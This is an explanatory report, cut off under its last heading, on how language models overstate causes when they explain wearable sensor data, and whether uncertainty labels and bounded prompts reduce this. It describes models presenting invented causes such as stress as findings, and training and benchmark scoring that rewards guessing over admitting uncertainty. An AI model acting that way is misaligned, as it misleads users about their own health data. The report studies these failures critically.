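# Do uncertainty labels reduce overconfident explanations of sensor data by language models?

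## Sensor data, machine-written explanations and uncertainty labels

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now explain people's sensor data to them. A watch counts steps and heartbeats, a phone logs location and screen use, and a model writes a few sentences about what changed and why. Those sentences often name a cause, such as stress or fatigue, that no sensor recorded. An uncertainty label is a word, number or grade attached to a claim to show how far the reader can rely on it, such as "probably", "70 per cent" or "insufficient data". Such a label might make the model write more cautiously or make the reader more careful, and either effect can occur without the other.

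Products of this kind are already common. *Google's plan to win the AI health race?* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a coach in Google's health app that summarises trends in sleep and exercise, and noted that Samsung, the ring maker Oura and the wristband company Whoop had also added machine-written observations. *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health reached Android phones in November 2026. Google's coach might tell a user that a 4-mile run counted towards a weekly goal of 20 miles, or that the user was more rested after a few extra hours of sleep. The first remark requires only addition, but the second is an interpretation, because a wristband measures pulse and movement, not how rested the user feels.

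### What the sensors record

A data stream is a series of measurements over time, such as steps, heart rate, hours of sleep or phone use. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Vital Insight*, interviewed 12 researchers who work with such data, and one of them pointed out that a phone's GPS position is the person's position only while the person carries the phone. Most streams also have gaps. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, gave Garmin watches to students in the Netherlands for 85 days. Even after the researchers excluded students with less than a quarter of valid data points, the median share of missing values was 42 per cent for the watch's stress score and 46 per cent for sleep duration. Some of the missing stress values reflect exercise, because the watch returns a negative number both when it has too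 few readings and when the wearer is physically active, and the researchers coded both as missing.

The values that do arrive can be wrong. One researcher Li and colleagues interviewed recalled a participant who knocked a motion sensor loose and put it in a drawer without telling anyone. The sensor kept reporting short bursts of movement, and the team could not work out why until they spoke to the participant. Processing also adds errors. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses student data in which one day has 25.67 hours of sleep, and the same processing marks it as an unusually poor night.

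Even a complete and accurate stream may measure something other than what the reader cares about. A proxy is a measurement that stands in for something not measured, as phone use may stand in for sociability. Garmin's stress score is a proxy that a proprietary formula computes from heart rate, variation in heart rate and movement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Siepe and colleagues compared the score with the students' own answers, four times a day, to the statement "I feel stressed right now". When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary), the watch's score rose on average by only 0.026 of a standard deviation. For a substantial number of students, the score and reported stress moved in opposite directions. The association was slightly stronger for tiredness, at 0.082 in the expected direction, and clearly stronger for sleep.

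One likely reason is that pleasant feelings also speed up the heart. Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, said in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) that a raised heart rate may come from fear or excitement, and doubted that "objective" is the right word for wearable data. A scoping review, *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, lists a study by van der Mee and colleagues in which the Garmin score was associated with positive moods of high and moderate intensity, but not with agitated negative ones. These findings don't prove that the watch measures the heart incorrectly, and Siepe and colleagues allow that bodily stress and felt stress may differ. The mismatch still matters for a written explanation, because most people will read "you were stressed" as a statement about how they felt.

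### How a model turns measurements into prose

Narration is a model's prose account of what data show and why. Before a model can narrate, a system has to put the measurements into a form the model can read. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardian Angel, a cheap wearable without a screen, built for low- and middle-income countries. The device gives the model the raw sensor waveforms, and the model replies over WhatsApp.

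Other systems process the sensor data before a language model interprets it. In *Bloom* (2025), a coaching model requests a type of measurement and a date. A program on the phone then totals the Apple health data by day, week or month, and returns the totals as text with a description of their origin. *By My Eyes* (2024) plots the readings as charts and gives them to a model that accepts images. The system in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) uses one model to compute, for instance, whether the user's running has become faster since last month, and another to interpret figures using medical records and health knowledge.

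The form of the data limits what the model can detect about gaps. A weekly average from three days of wear looks the same as one from seven unless the program also sends the number of days. A chart shows a gap only if the plotting program leaves a space there instead of drawing a line across it. In any form, a step count does not show why the person took that many steps. When a narration gives a reason, the model has either found it in something the person reported or supplied it from general knowledge.

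### A day with few steps

Suppose that a person's watch counts 2,100 steps on a day when the usual figure is 7,800. The watch also recorded a short night's sleep. Six hours of phone data are missing, and the person has filled in no mood report. The person asks why the day was so inactive, and a model writes:

> You took 2,100 steps, far fewer than your usual 7,800, after a short night's sleep. Stress drained your energy and kept you from your normal routine.

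The first sentence matches the record, but the second has almost no support in it. Short sleep and little walking may be somewhat more common among people under stress, but illness, a late party, a long train journey or a watch left on its charger all afternoon would leave the same traces. The second sentence is an example of epistemic overreach, which means that an explanation implies more than the available evidence can justify. Zhu and colleagues introduced the term in an audit of machine-written explanations of students' unusual days. Even if the person was in fact stressed, the explanation would still overreach, because the model had no good grounds for it. Softer wording such as "This may reflect stress" would overreach too, because it still singles out one cause without any reason in the record to prefer it.

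Readers can detect a plain factual error by comparing the text with the device's measurements. For example, TechRadar's *'Nonstop lies from the AI'* (August 2026) reports a Fitbit user's complaint about a workout summary that included statistics on exercise form, which the user's device cannot analyse. The same comparison would not reveal a problem with the sentence about stress, because nothing in the record of the low-step day contradicts it.

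Researchers try to limit overreach through the prompt. An open prompt lets the model explain the data with few restrictions. A bounded prompt restricts the model to the listed evidence and requires it to name what is missing, separate observation from inference and express doubt. On the low-step day, a model that followed a bounded prompt would report, even without labeling any claim, that steps and sleep were below normal, that six hours of phone data and the mood report are missing, and that the cause is unknown.

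### Three kinds of label

A confidence label is a word or number saying how likely a claim is to be true. With such a label, the account of the low-step day reads:

> You took 2,100 steps, far fewer than your usual 7,800, after a short night's sleep. Stress had drained your energy and kept you from your normal routine. *Confidence that stress was the cause: 70%.*

The test of such a number is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 claims that it marks 70 per cent are true. In symbols, P(true | stated confidence = p) = p for every value of p that the model uses. One day cannot confirm or refute the 70 per cent, and even many days may not settle it because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the true cause of an unusual day is often missing from the data.

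An evidence-adequacy label is a word or grade saying whether there is enough relevant data to support a claim at all:

> You took 2,100 steps, far fewer than your usual 7,800, after a short night's sleep. Stress had drained your energy and kept you from your normal routine. *Evidence for a cause: inadequate. Six hours of phone data and the mood report are missing.*

This label conflicts with the sentence before it. A writer who took the grade seriously would have deleted the stress.

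Adequacy labels vary in how finely they grade evidence. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (Eliza and Rahman, 2026), a study of chart descriptions for blind and low-vision readers, had models grade the available evidence from 0, completely absent, to 5, present and fully sufficient. *Peerify* (2026), a test of how well claims in peer reviews match the manuscripts under review, uses verbal labels instead. These include "not supported", where the manuscript contradicts the claim or plainly lacks what the claim asserts, and "not determined", where the manuscript has too little information to decide. In the sensor data for the low-step day, "you walked more than usual" is not supported, while "you were stressed" is not determined. If both claims had the same label, the reader couldn't tell that the data contradict the first but leave the second open.

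A claim-source label marks whether the model read a claim from the data, derived it from the data or added it. Eliza and Rahman's models used the labels DIRECT, DERIVED and SPECULATIVE. The figure of 2,100 steps is direct, the calculated 73 per cent drop from the usual count is derived, and the claim about stress is speculative.

Designers do not always distinguish between these labels. Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, argue that sensor data give a chatbot's words an "illusion of objectivity", and they would replace "you are stressed" with the more neutral "heightened arousal detected". This is a design argument, not an experimental result. They also want health chatbots to mark uncertainty, and they list probability, confidence and evidence together as the things to mark. But how probable a claim is does not depend only on how much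 data there is. The phone recorded nothing during the six missing hours, yet 99 per cent confidence that the person stayed in the same country would be reasonable, because of what people ordinarily do. Three complete years of step counts and a steady routine would justify about 50 per cent confidence that tomorrow's count will exceed the person's median. Taking a claim directly from the data also does not guarantee that it is true, since a model could repeat the recorded 25.67 hours of sleep, which is longer than a day.

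### Who produces the label

The model that writes an explanation can also label it. In Eliza and Rahman's procedure, each model first graded the evidence, then wrote its description with a source mark on every claim. They treat the marks as the model's own unverified account of where its claims came from. This arrangement needs only one request to produce both text and labels, but a model that mistakes a guess for a sensor reading is likely to mislabel it as well.

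A second model can judge the text instead. The automatic judge in *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), a system that forms scientific claims from datasets, rates whether each claim has sufficient evidence. It is instructed to mark down claims that turn an association into a cause or generalise beyond the scope of the tests. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) describes WEQA, a system for wearable data that checks the evidence for its answers against outside knowledge. A separate judge can assess the claim and the record afresh, but if it was trained on text similar to the first model's, it may rate the same explanations as plausible.

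An ordinary program can count missing data without a language model. Zhu and colleagues gave their models a summary of missing data alongside the measurements. Garmin's negative stress value is a crude label of the same kind, and it is confusing because it covers both too little data and too much movement. Counting is reliable, but on the low-step day a program can report only that six hours are missing. It cannot determine whether those hours matter to the question. If every phone reading had arrived, the program would have reported no gap in the phone data, but the claim about stress would still have been unsupported.

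### Effects on the text and on the reader

The timing of a label affects what it can do. If the narrating model has to grade the evidence before it writes, a low grade becomes part of the text it continues from and may make it less likely to attribute the data to stress. A label that a second model or a program adds afterwards leaves the explanation unchanged unless the system sends the text back for revision. Researchers can test whether a label changes what the model writes by comparing narrations of the same data with and without the label and counting the claims that go beyond the evidence.

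Whether a label changes what readers believe has to be tested separately, with people. A reader of the low-step account may remember the sentence about stress and skip the word "inadequate" after it. Another may take "70%" as a sign that the watch has measured stress, and believe the explanation more firmly than if it had no number. The experiment should measure overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A label that led people to reject every explanation would eliminate overreliance, but they would also reject sound explanations, so a fair experiment has to include both sound and wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues, like Eliza and Rahman, measured only the text that models produced, not how readers responded to it.

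## Why language models supply causes the data do not show

The record for the low-step day contained a step count, a short night's sleep and a six-hour gap, and the model added stress as a cause. Researchers have proposed several explanations for such additions, including how developers train and score models, how well models read sensor signals, and what the user asks for. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about what an uncertainty label could fix.

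### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace invented statements to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The paper compares writing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and proves that a model that would sort badly must also write errors:

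err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies when sorting an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

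The reason one person walked little on one day is the same sort of fact. No training text contains it, and general knowledge supplies only a list of common reasons. This is an analogy, because the theorem assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where that assumption fails. They also say that invention is avoidable, since a program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never invent anything.

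In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model's behaviour and could train it to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scale may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up information.

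The authors' remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the test's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the test's designer chooses. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right, answering beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

With no penalty, t is 0 and answering always pays. Suppose that a model names stress as the cause of the low-step day and has a 40 per cent chance of being right:

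| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for naming stress | Expected score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | 0 |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Telling a model that it may abstain does not always stop it from guessing. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

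### How often current models guess

Models now differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a factual test that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, it was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that this model nonetheless came second in accuracy.

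The same results show that the scoring rule changes which model looks best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of one half. Fable 5.1's net score was 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its 11 per cent rate implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. A developer who compared the models by net score instead of accuracy would see Carbon ahead by eight points instead of behind by about nine.

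A model can guess less without giving fewer right answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Those figures come from the earlier version of the questions, so they do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra. The incentive to guess has also weakened slightly, because the composite index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives 5 per cent of its weight to avoiding wrong answers on this test and 10 per cent to accuracy.

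These figures fit the account of Kalai and colleagues, but they don't show why the models differ. They also come from short questions with known answers, whereas an explanation of sensor data contains several claims, and often nobody knows the true cause. Kalai and colleagues extend their theory to longer texts by counting any text with at least one falsehood as an error, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. A model that rarely guesses at facts about law or history might still attribute the low-step day to stress, because the test measures recall, while explaining that day requires judging a record.

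If scoring is the main reason models supply unsupported causes, a label should help when it makes "cause unknown" a complete and acceptable answer. Requiring an evidence-adequacy grade before the explanation could do this, especially if the instructions also state the penalty for a wrong cause. A percentage added after the explanation would help less, because the model could name stress as the cause and write "40%" beside it without penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) puts the penalty into training instead, by adding a score for well-calibrated confidence to the reward for right answers.

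### A preference for plain assertion

Human preferences, as well as tests, shape a language model during post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then learns to write text that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident prose, the language model will learn to write it.

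*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this preference. It compared plain statements with statements that contained a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", or a weakener, such as "I think". The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. The paper also counted these expressions in answers that human raters had chosen or rejected. The raters chose plain text slightly more often than strengthened text, but they tended to reject weakened answers. Models trained with human feedback used more strengtheners than weakeners, and models without that training used more weakeners than strengtheners.

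Raters therefore favour flat assertions such as "Stress drained your energy". Removing words such as "certainly" from a model's output would not change this sentence. The raters' preference is partly reasonable, because hedging the step count ("you may have taken about 2,100 steps") would only make the text worse. But flat assertion does harm when the model also uses it to state the cause.

Other evidence supports this less directly. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, and afterwards the match was worse. The charts do not separate the effect of raters from the rest of that training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if a reward favours confident and wordy answers over accurate ones, training will push a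 model towards detailed fabrications. This is a theoretical argument, not an experiment on raters, but it is relevant to sensor explanations because a two-sentence account has room to include a cause, unlike a bare step count.

The measurements of raters date from 2024, and developers have since changed their models and training. Guessing fell sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that developers can reduce a model's tendency to answer confidently. However, a drop in wrong answers about facts does not show that the prose has become more tentative.

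A label lets the model record uncertainty outside the sentence, so the sentence can keep the unhedged style that raters like. The likely result is the mismatch between sentence and label in the earlier example. The reader would gain some information from the label, but the explanation would still claim more than the data support. If developers then trained the model on people's ratings of labelled explanations, raters who dislike hedges might also dislike low grades, and the grades would drift upwards.

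### Weak reading of signals and strong knowledge of stories

The explanations based on scoring and style assume that the model could have interpreted the sensor data correctly. Sometimes it cannot interpret the data well enough to tell what happened, but it can still guess an activity and readily describe it the way people usually do.

In *TRACE-TS*, Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files, on seven public datasets from motion sensors worn on the body. They prompted the models to reason step by step about short stretches of data and then name the activity, such as walking or opening a drawer. On average the models named the right activity in 19 to 28 per cent of cases, so most of the answers they gave reasons for were wrong. The two best specialist systems, which produce a label and no explanation, averaged 80 and 81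 per cent. The comparison favours the specialists, because the researchers had adapted them to each dataset with labelled examples, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models.

On CAPTURE-24, one of the datasets, GPT-OSS 120B reached 54 per cent accuracy, not far below the specialists. On a measure that gives rare activities as much weight as common ones, it scored only 31, against 58 and 59 for the two best specialists. This gap suggests that when the model could not read the signal, it often named common activities and missed rare ones.

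In one recording, a person wearing sensors opened a drawer, and a synchronised video confirmed it. OpenTSLM, a language model adapted to sensor data, answered "walking" and cited "regular, repeated footfalls". TimeMQA, a similar model, answered "Clean Table" and referred to lifting and placing objects. Each explanation describes what the named activity is usually like, and a reader without the video would have little reason to doubt either one.

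Such errors are hard to detect from the wording of an explanation. Rastogi and colleagues used a standard text-similarity score to compare explanations written by their own system, TRACE-TS, with reference explanations. Explanations that led to the right activity averaged 95.61, and those that led to the wrong one averaged 95.45.

TRACE-TS is designed to base a model's explanations on the sensor data. A specialist classifier first marks which sensors and moments most affected its decision. A large language model turns these marks into a chain of reasoning that lists the observations behind each conclusion. A small language model then learns to write such chains directly from the sensor data. The small model named the right activity in 84 per cent of cases. When the researchers left the marks out of the training material, accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points, to 81 per cent. But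 the score for how well the model's observations matched the reference ones fell from 21.5 out of 100 to zero. A model can therefore name the right activity and give reasons that have no basis in the sensor data.

That score is limited as evidence because the researchers built the reference chains from the same marks. As a check, they had five people compare pairs of explanations without knowing which version of the system wrote each one. These people preferred the version trained with the marks in 82 per cent of judgments. The full system's low score of 21.5 may also understate the quality of its explanations. Experts rated their support in the sensor data at an average of 4.15 out of 5, and where many sensors record the same movement, two sound explanations can cite different sensors.

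How much these results apply to a health app depends on what data the app gives the model. Guardian Angel, the wearable that sends raw waveforms to a language model, relies on the skill that Rastogi and colleagues tested. Bloom mostly avoids the problem because a program on the phone first computes daily or weekly totals, and comparing totals such as 2,100 and 7,800 takes no special skill.

Even when given totals, however, models still tend towards familiar explanations. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that models learn common patterns of explanation from text, including the way that "because" introduces a reason. Accounts that begin with a bad night and a quiet day often go on to mention stress or fatigue. People who write about an inactive day usually know why they were inactive, so training text probably contains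 few accounts that say the reason is unknown.

Labels that a model writes itself offer little protection against misreading the signal, because a model that mistakes a drawer for a walk would presumably mislabel the footfalls too. A program or specialist classifier that measures the signal separately would offer better protection, as would training like that used in TRACE-TS. When the model has plain totals, a label could still help prevent a familiar story about stress, because the model can identify from its input that no stream measures stress.

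### What the question "why?" takes for granted

The person on the low-step day asked why the day was so inactive. The question reasonably assumes that there was a reason, but it also suggests that the model can find that reason in the record. This may be false, because sensors mostly record effects rather than causes. If the person had asked only what had changed, the model could have answered from the numbers.

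Philosophers call reasoning from an effect to a likely cause abduction. In the usual example, which Floridi and colleagues repeat, someone comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it rained, although a sprinkler would also have wet the grass. They distinguish proposing an explanation from testing it, and argue that language models only propose explanations unless another system lets them check the facts. They acknowledge that their wider claim, that models do not reason, is disputed. The dispute makes little difference for the low-step day, because even a perfect reasoner could not tell from the record whether the cause was stress, illness or a long train journey.

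A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours stress over no stress. Suppose that such low step counts occur on 25 per cent of this person's stressed days and 20 per cent of other days, and that short nights precede 30 per cent of stressed days and 25 per cent of others. Dividing each pair gives ratios of 1.25 for low steps and 1.2 for short sleep. These figures are illustrative, but ratios not far above 1 are plausible, because Siepe and colleagues found that students' reported stress was only loosely related even to the watch's own stress score.

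Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of stress by the likelihood ratios. If the two observations are independent once it is known whether the person was stressed, then

odds of stress = (0.30 / 0.70) × 1.25 × 1.2 ≈ 0.64

probability of stress = 0.64 / 1.64 ≈ 0.39

Short sleep and a low step count both fit the stress explanation, but together they raise its probability only from 30 to 39 per cent. The true rise may be smaller, because people tend to walk less after a short night whether or not they are stressed. If short sleep accounted for the whole link between stress and a low step count, the step count would add no evidence once the sleep was known, and the probability would be about 34 per cent.

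Each extra data stream of the same kind would help only a little. The 70 per cent confidence label in the earlier example would require a combined likelihood ratio of about 5.4, and the two streams together give only 1.5. Closing that gap would take about seven more independent streams, each with a ratio of 1.2. Real streams from one body on one day are seldom independent, which may be part of why Zhu and colleagues found that richer data did not reliably reduce overreach.

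Knowing that one explanation fits the data also doesn't show how well other explanations fit. Suppose the person is ill on 5 per cent of days, and that low steps have a likelihood ratio of 4 for illness and short sleep has one of 1.5. The same two observations then raise the probability of illness from 5 to 24 per cent. Stress is still more probable than illness, but mainly because it was more common to begin with, and the observations are much stronger evidence for illness. A model that names stress here is reporting what is common among people, but its answer reads as a finding about this person's day.

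For the sentence to be true, the person must have been stressed, and the stress must also have kept them from walking. Many stressed people have quiet days for other reasons. In the example, 25 per cent of stressed days have low step counts, but so do 20 per cent of other days. If stress never makes this person walk more and no third factor produces the link, stress caused the low count on only about one in five of the stressed days with low steps. The probability that stress caused this quiet day is therefore about 0.39 × 0.2, or 8 per cent. Under a scoring rule that takes off one point for a wrong answer, naming stress as the cause would have an expected score of 0.08 − 0.92 = −0.84.

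A confidence label would therefore have to state which claim it applies to. On these figures, "39%" would be right for "you were stressed" but nearly five times too high for "stress kept you from your normal routine". An evidence-adequacy label suits this problem better, if whoever assigns the grade compares stress with other possible causes instead of only counting missing readings.

Changing the question might reduce invented causes as much as adding an uncertainty label. A bounded prompt, for example, does not imply that the record contains a cause. If the wording of the question is the main reason models invent causes, a bounded prompt should remove most of them, and adding a label should change the text very little. If misread signals are the main reason, the errors should persist under both prompts, and both the explanations and their labels are likely to be wrong.

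## Audits of how far explanations go beyond the evidence

Zhu and colleagues tried a bounded prompt on student data in May 2026, and their measure of epistemic overreach fell by about two fifths. The implications for uncertainty labels depend on which days they chose, what the prompts contained and how they scored the text.

### 829 unusual days

The days came from three collections of phone and wearable data on American college students. StudentLife covers 48 students at Dartmouth over a ten-week term, GLOBEM covers 497 at the University of Washington over four years, and CollegeExperience covers 215 at Dartmouth over several years. Zhu and colleagues looked for days when a student's activity, sleep or mood fell below that student's recent level. For each day they calculated a z-score, which is the day's value minus the recent average, divided by the standard deviation of the recent values.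 They kept days with a z-score of −1 or lower, a mild standard that about one day in six meets if the values follow a bell curve.

The researchers sampled up to 100 days of each type from each collection. StudentLife had only 29 usable mood days, so the total was 829 days instead of 900. For each day, the model received the measurements for that day and the two before it, the student's usual levels, and a summary of missing data.

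The evidence came in three sets of increasing size. The smallest held activity, sleep and mood. The middle set added signs of social contact and phone use, such as conversations, calls and screen time. The largest added context. For StudentLife, this was the student's own classes and deadlines, and for the other two collections, it was location and the university's public calendar.

Both prompts contained the same request, to explain what may have contributed to the unusual day. The bounded prompt added six rules:

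1. Use only the listed evidence.
2. Propose no cause that cannot be traced to the data.
3. Treat absent values as missing and acknowledge important gaps.
4. Use hedged language, such as "may suggest", when the evidence is weak.
5. Separate observations from interpretations.
6. Cite no cause that came after the day in question.

Three small models wrote the explanations: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Each model explained each of the 829 days six times, once for every combination of three amounts of evidence and two prompts, which gives 14,922 explanations in total.

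### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

To build a scoring scheme, the researchers read 100 of the explanations, noted how they went beyond the data, and turned the faults into 16 yes-or-no items. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged every explanation against the evidence its writer had received. Its instructions ruled out outside knowledge and common-sense assumptions that might rescue a weak explanation. The score is the share of items marked "yes":

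overreach score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) / 16

where each x is 1 if the explanation has that fault and 0 if it does not.

On one day in the StudentLife data, a student hardly moved and slept for 13.86 hours. Under the bounded prompt, Llama wrote that the data could not establish the reason for the low activity, but it still offered possible reasons. The judge marked five faults, giving a score of 5/16, or about 0.31: an unsupported cause, assumed context, overstated certainty, too broad a conclusion about the student, and an inferred condition. GPT-5-nano, also under the bounded prompt, scored 0 on a similar day with very little movement and 11.65 hours of sleep. It described the measurements, compared them with the days before and named no cause.

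The items fall into five groups, and the judge marked some groups far more often than others:

| Group | Items | Example of a fault | Mean share of items marked, open prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 3 | Naming a cause the record does not support | 0.295 to 0.394 |
| Confidence | 3 | Presenting speculation as established | 0.232 to 0.263 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring a psychological state | 0.167 to 0.220 |
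| Missing context | 3 | Ignoring a relevant gap in the data | 0.017 to 0.035 |
| Timing | 4 | Blaming a later event for an earlier one | about 0 |

Unsupported causes were the largest fault in all three collections. The models usually described the unusual measurement correctly and kept the three days in order, but then added a cause that the data didn't support. Because the four timing items almost never applied, the highest score an explanation could realistically get was 12/16, or 0.75, so an average of 0.15 is less reassuring than it would be on a scale that reached 1.

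In StudentLife, at least 39 per cent of explanations written under the open prompt contained an unsupported causal claim, and the minimum for GLOBEM was about 30 per cent. These minimums follow from the table because the average share of causal items marked cannot be larger than the share of explanations with at least one such mark.

No item in the scheme checks whether the measurements are possible or whether the explanation quotes them correctly. One GLOBEM day had 25.67 recorded hours of sleep, and GPT-5-nano suggested reasons for the supposedly poor night. The judge gave that explanation 0.375 for its unsupported causes and certainty, but the score does not reflect that the model was explaining a processing error.

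### What the bounded prompt changed

In each cell of this table, the first figure is the mean score under the open prompt and the second is the mean under the bounded prompt:

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 (−45.8%) | 0.054 → 0.042 (−22.6%) | 0.090 → 0.060 (−33.5%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 (−12.6%) | 0.155 → 0.127 (−17.7%) | 0.137 → 0.128 (−5.9%) |
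| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 (−62.5%) | 0.207 → 0.080 (−61.4%) | 0.200 → 0.082 (−59.2%) |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 (−41.7%) | 0.139 → 0.083 (−40.3%) | 0.142 → 0.090 (−36.6%) |

In StudentLife, the average number of faults per explanation fell from 2.7 to 1.6. The drop was 39 to 40 per cent for each of unusual activity, sleep and mood.

The overall figure of two fifths describes none of the three models well. GPT-5-nano overreached most under the open prompt and improved most under the bounded one, accounting for between two thirds and three quarters of the average drop. Qwen's results barely changed. Its 5.9 per cent drop in CollegeExperience is only just statistically significant in the paper's test, which treats explanations of the same student's days as if they were independent.

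The bounded prompt made Llama's scores worse in some conditions. With the largest set of evidence in CollegeExperience, its score rose 67 per cent, from 0.016 to 0.026, which is about one extra fault in every six explanations. There were two similar rises in GLOBEM. Zhu and colleagues advise caution about the increases because the starting scores were so low.

### Richer data, richer stories

More evidence did not reliably help. Under the open prompt, the average score in StudentLife was 0.170 with the smallest evidence set, 0.167 with the middle set and 0.168 with the largest. The score fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience.

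Those two falls came mostly from Llama, whose GLOBEM score dropped from 0.123 to 0.016 as the evidence grew. GPT-5-nano's score rose slightly in all three collections. Llama's scores may have dropped because a very small model given a long list of measurements mostly repeats the list, which earns no marks. If so, Llama scored low because it explained little rather than because it judged the evidence well.

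Zhu and colleagues suggest that StudentLife had the highest scores because its data are easy to interpret. A model can easily attribute a bad night two days before a deadline to academic pressure, although the calendar does not record whether the student was worried. Adding data streams therefore gives the model more real observations to report, but also more material for constructing a plausible cause.

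### Why "may suggest stress" can still overreach

The fourth rule of the bounded prompt supplied the phrases "may suggest" and "is consistent with". Zhu and colleagues concluded that "hedging is not equivalent to grounding" after finding that the prompt made explanations more cautious but did not stop them from going beyond the data.

For the low-step day, the sentence "Stress drained your energy and kept you from your normal routine" would plausibly earn seven of the 16 marks, a score of 0.44. It names an unsupported cause, treats an association as a cause, adds a mechanism nobody observed (the drained energy) and infers a psychological state. It also overstates its certainty, lacks a hedge and ignores the six missing hours. Changing the wording to "Stress may have drained your energy" removes the marks for certainty and hedging, which lowers the score to 0.31. The other five marks remain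 because the record still contains nothing about stress.

"The data may suggest stress" implies that few steps and short sleep point more towards stress than towards other explanations. In the illustrative figures used earlier for the low-step day, those signs pointed four times as strongly towards illness as towards stress. "Consistent with stress" is even less informative, because almost any day is consistent with stress.

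A hedged explanation may still be useful. People usually know whether they were stressed, and a suggested cause may help them remember the day, which is one reason they track themselves. Both prompts also asked what *may* have contributed, so a model that offered a possibility was answering the question. Under the judge's strict rules, a friend's sensible guess would also count as overreach. A fairer answer might mention stress, illness, travel and an unworn watch, and add that the record cannot show which one was responsible. That would give the person something to think about without presenting one cause as a finding.

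With the bounded prompt, the models seem to have left out some causes and psychological states instead of only softening them, since the marks for causes and diagnoses fell most consistently, while those for confidence fell less evenly. Hedging alone could still explain the size of the drop, because two fewer marks lower a score by 0.125, which is more than the average drop in any of the three collections. Oddly, the explicit rule about hedging had the less reliable effect. In the 13.86-hour example, the judge marked overstated certainty even though Llama's explanation included a statement that the data could not establish the reason.

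### How far to trust the scores

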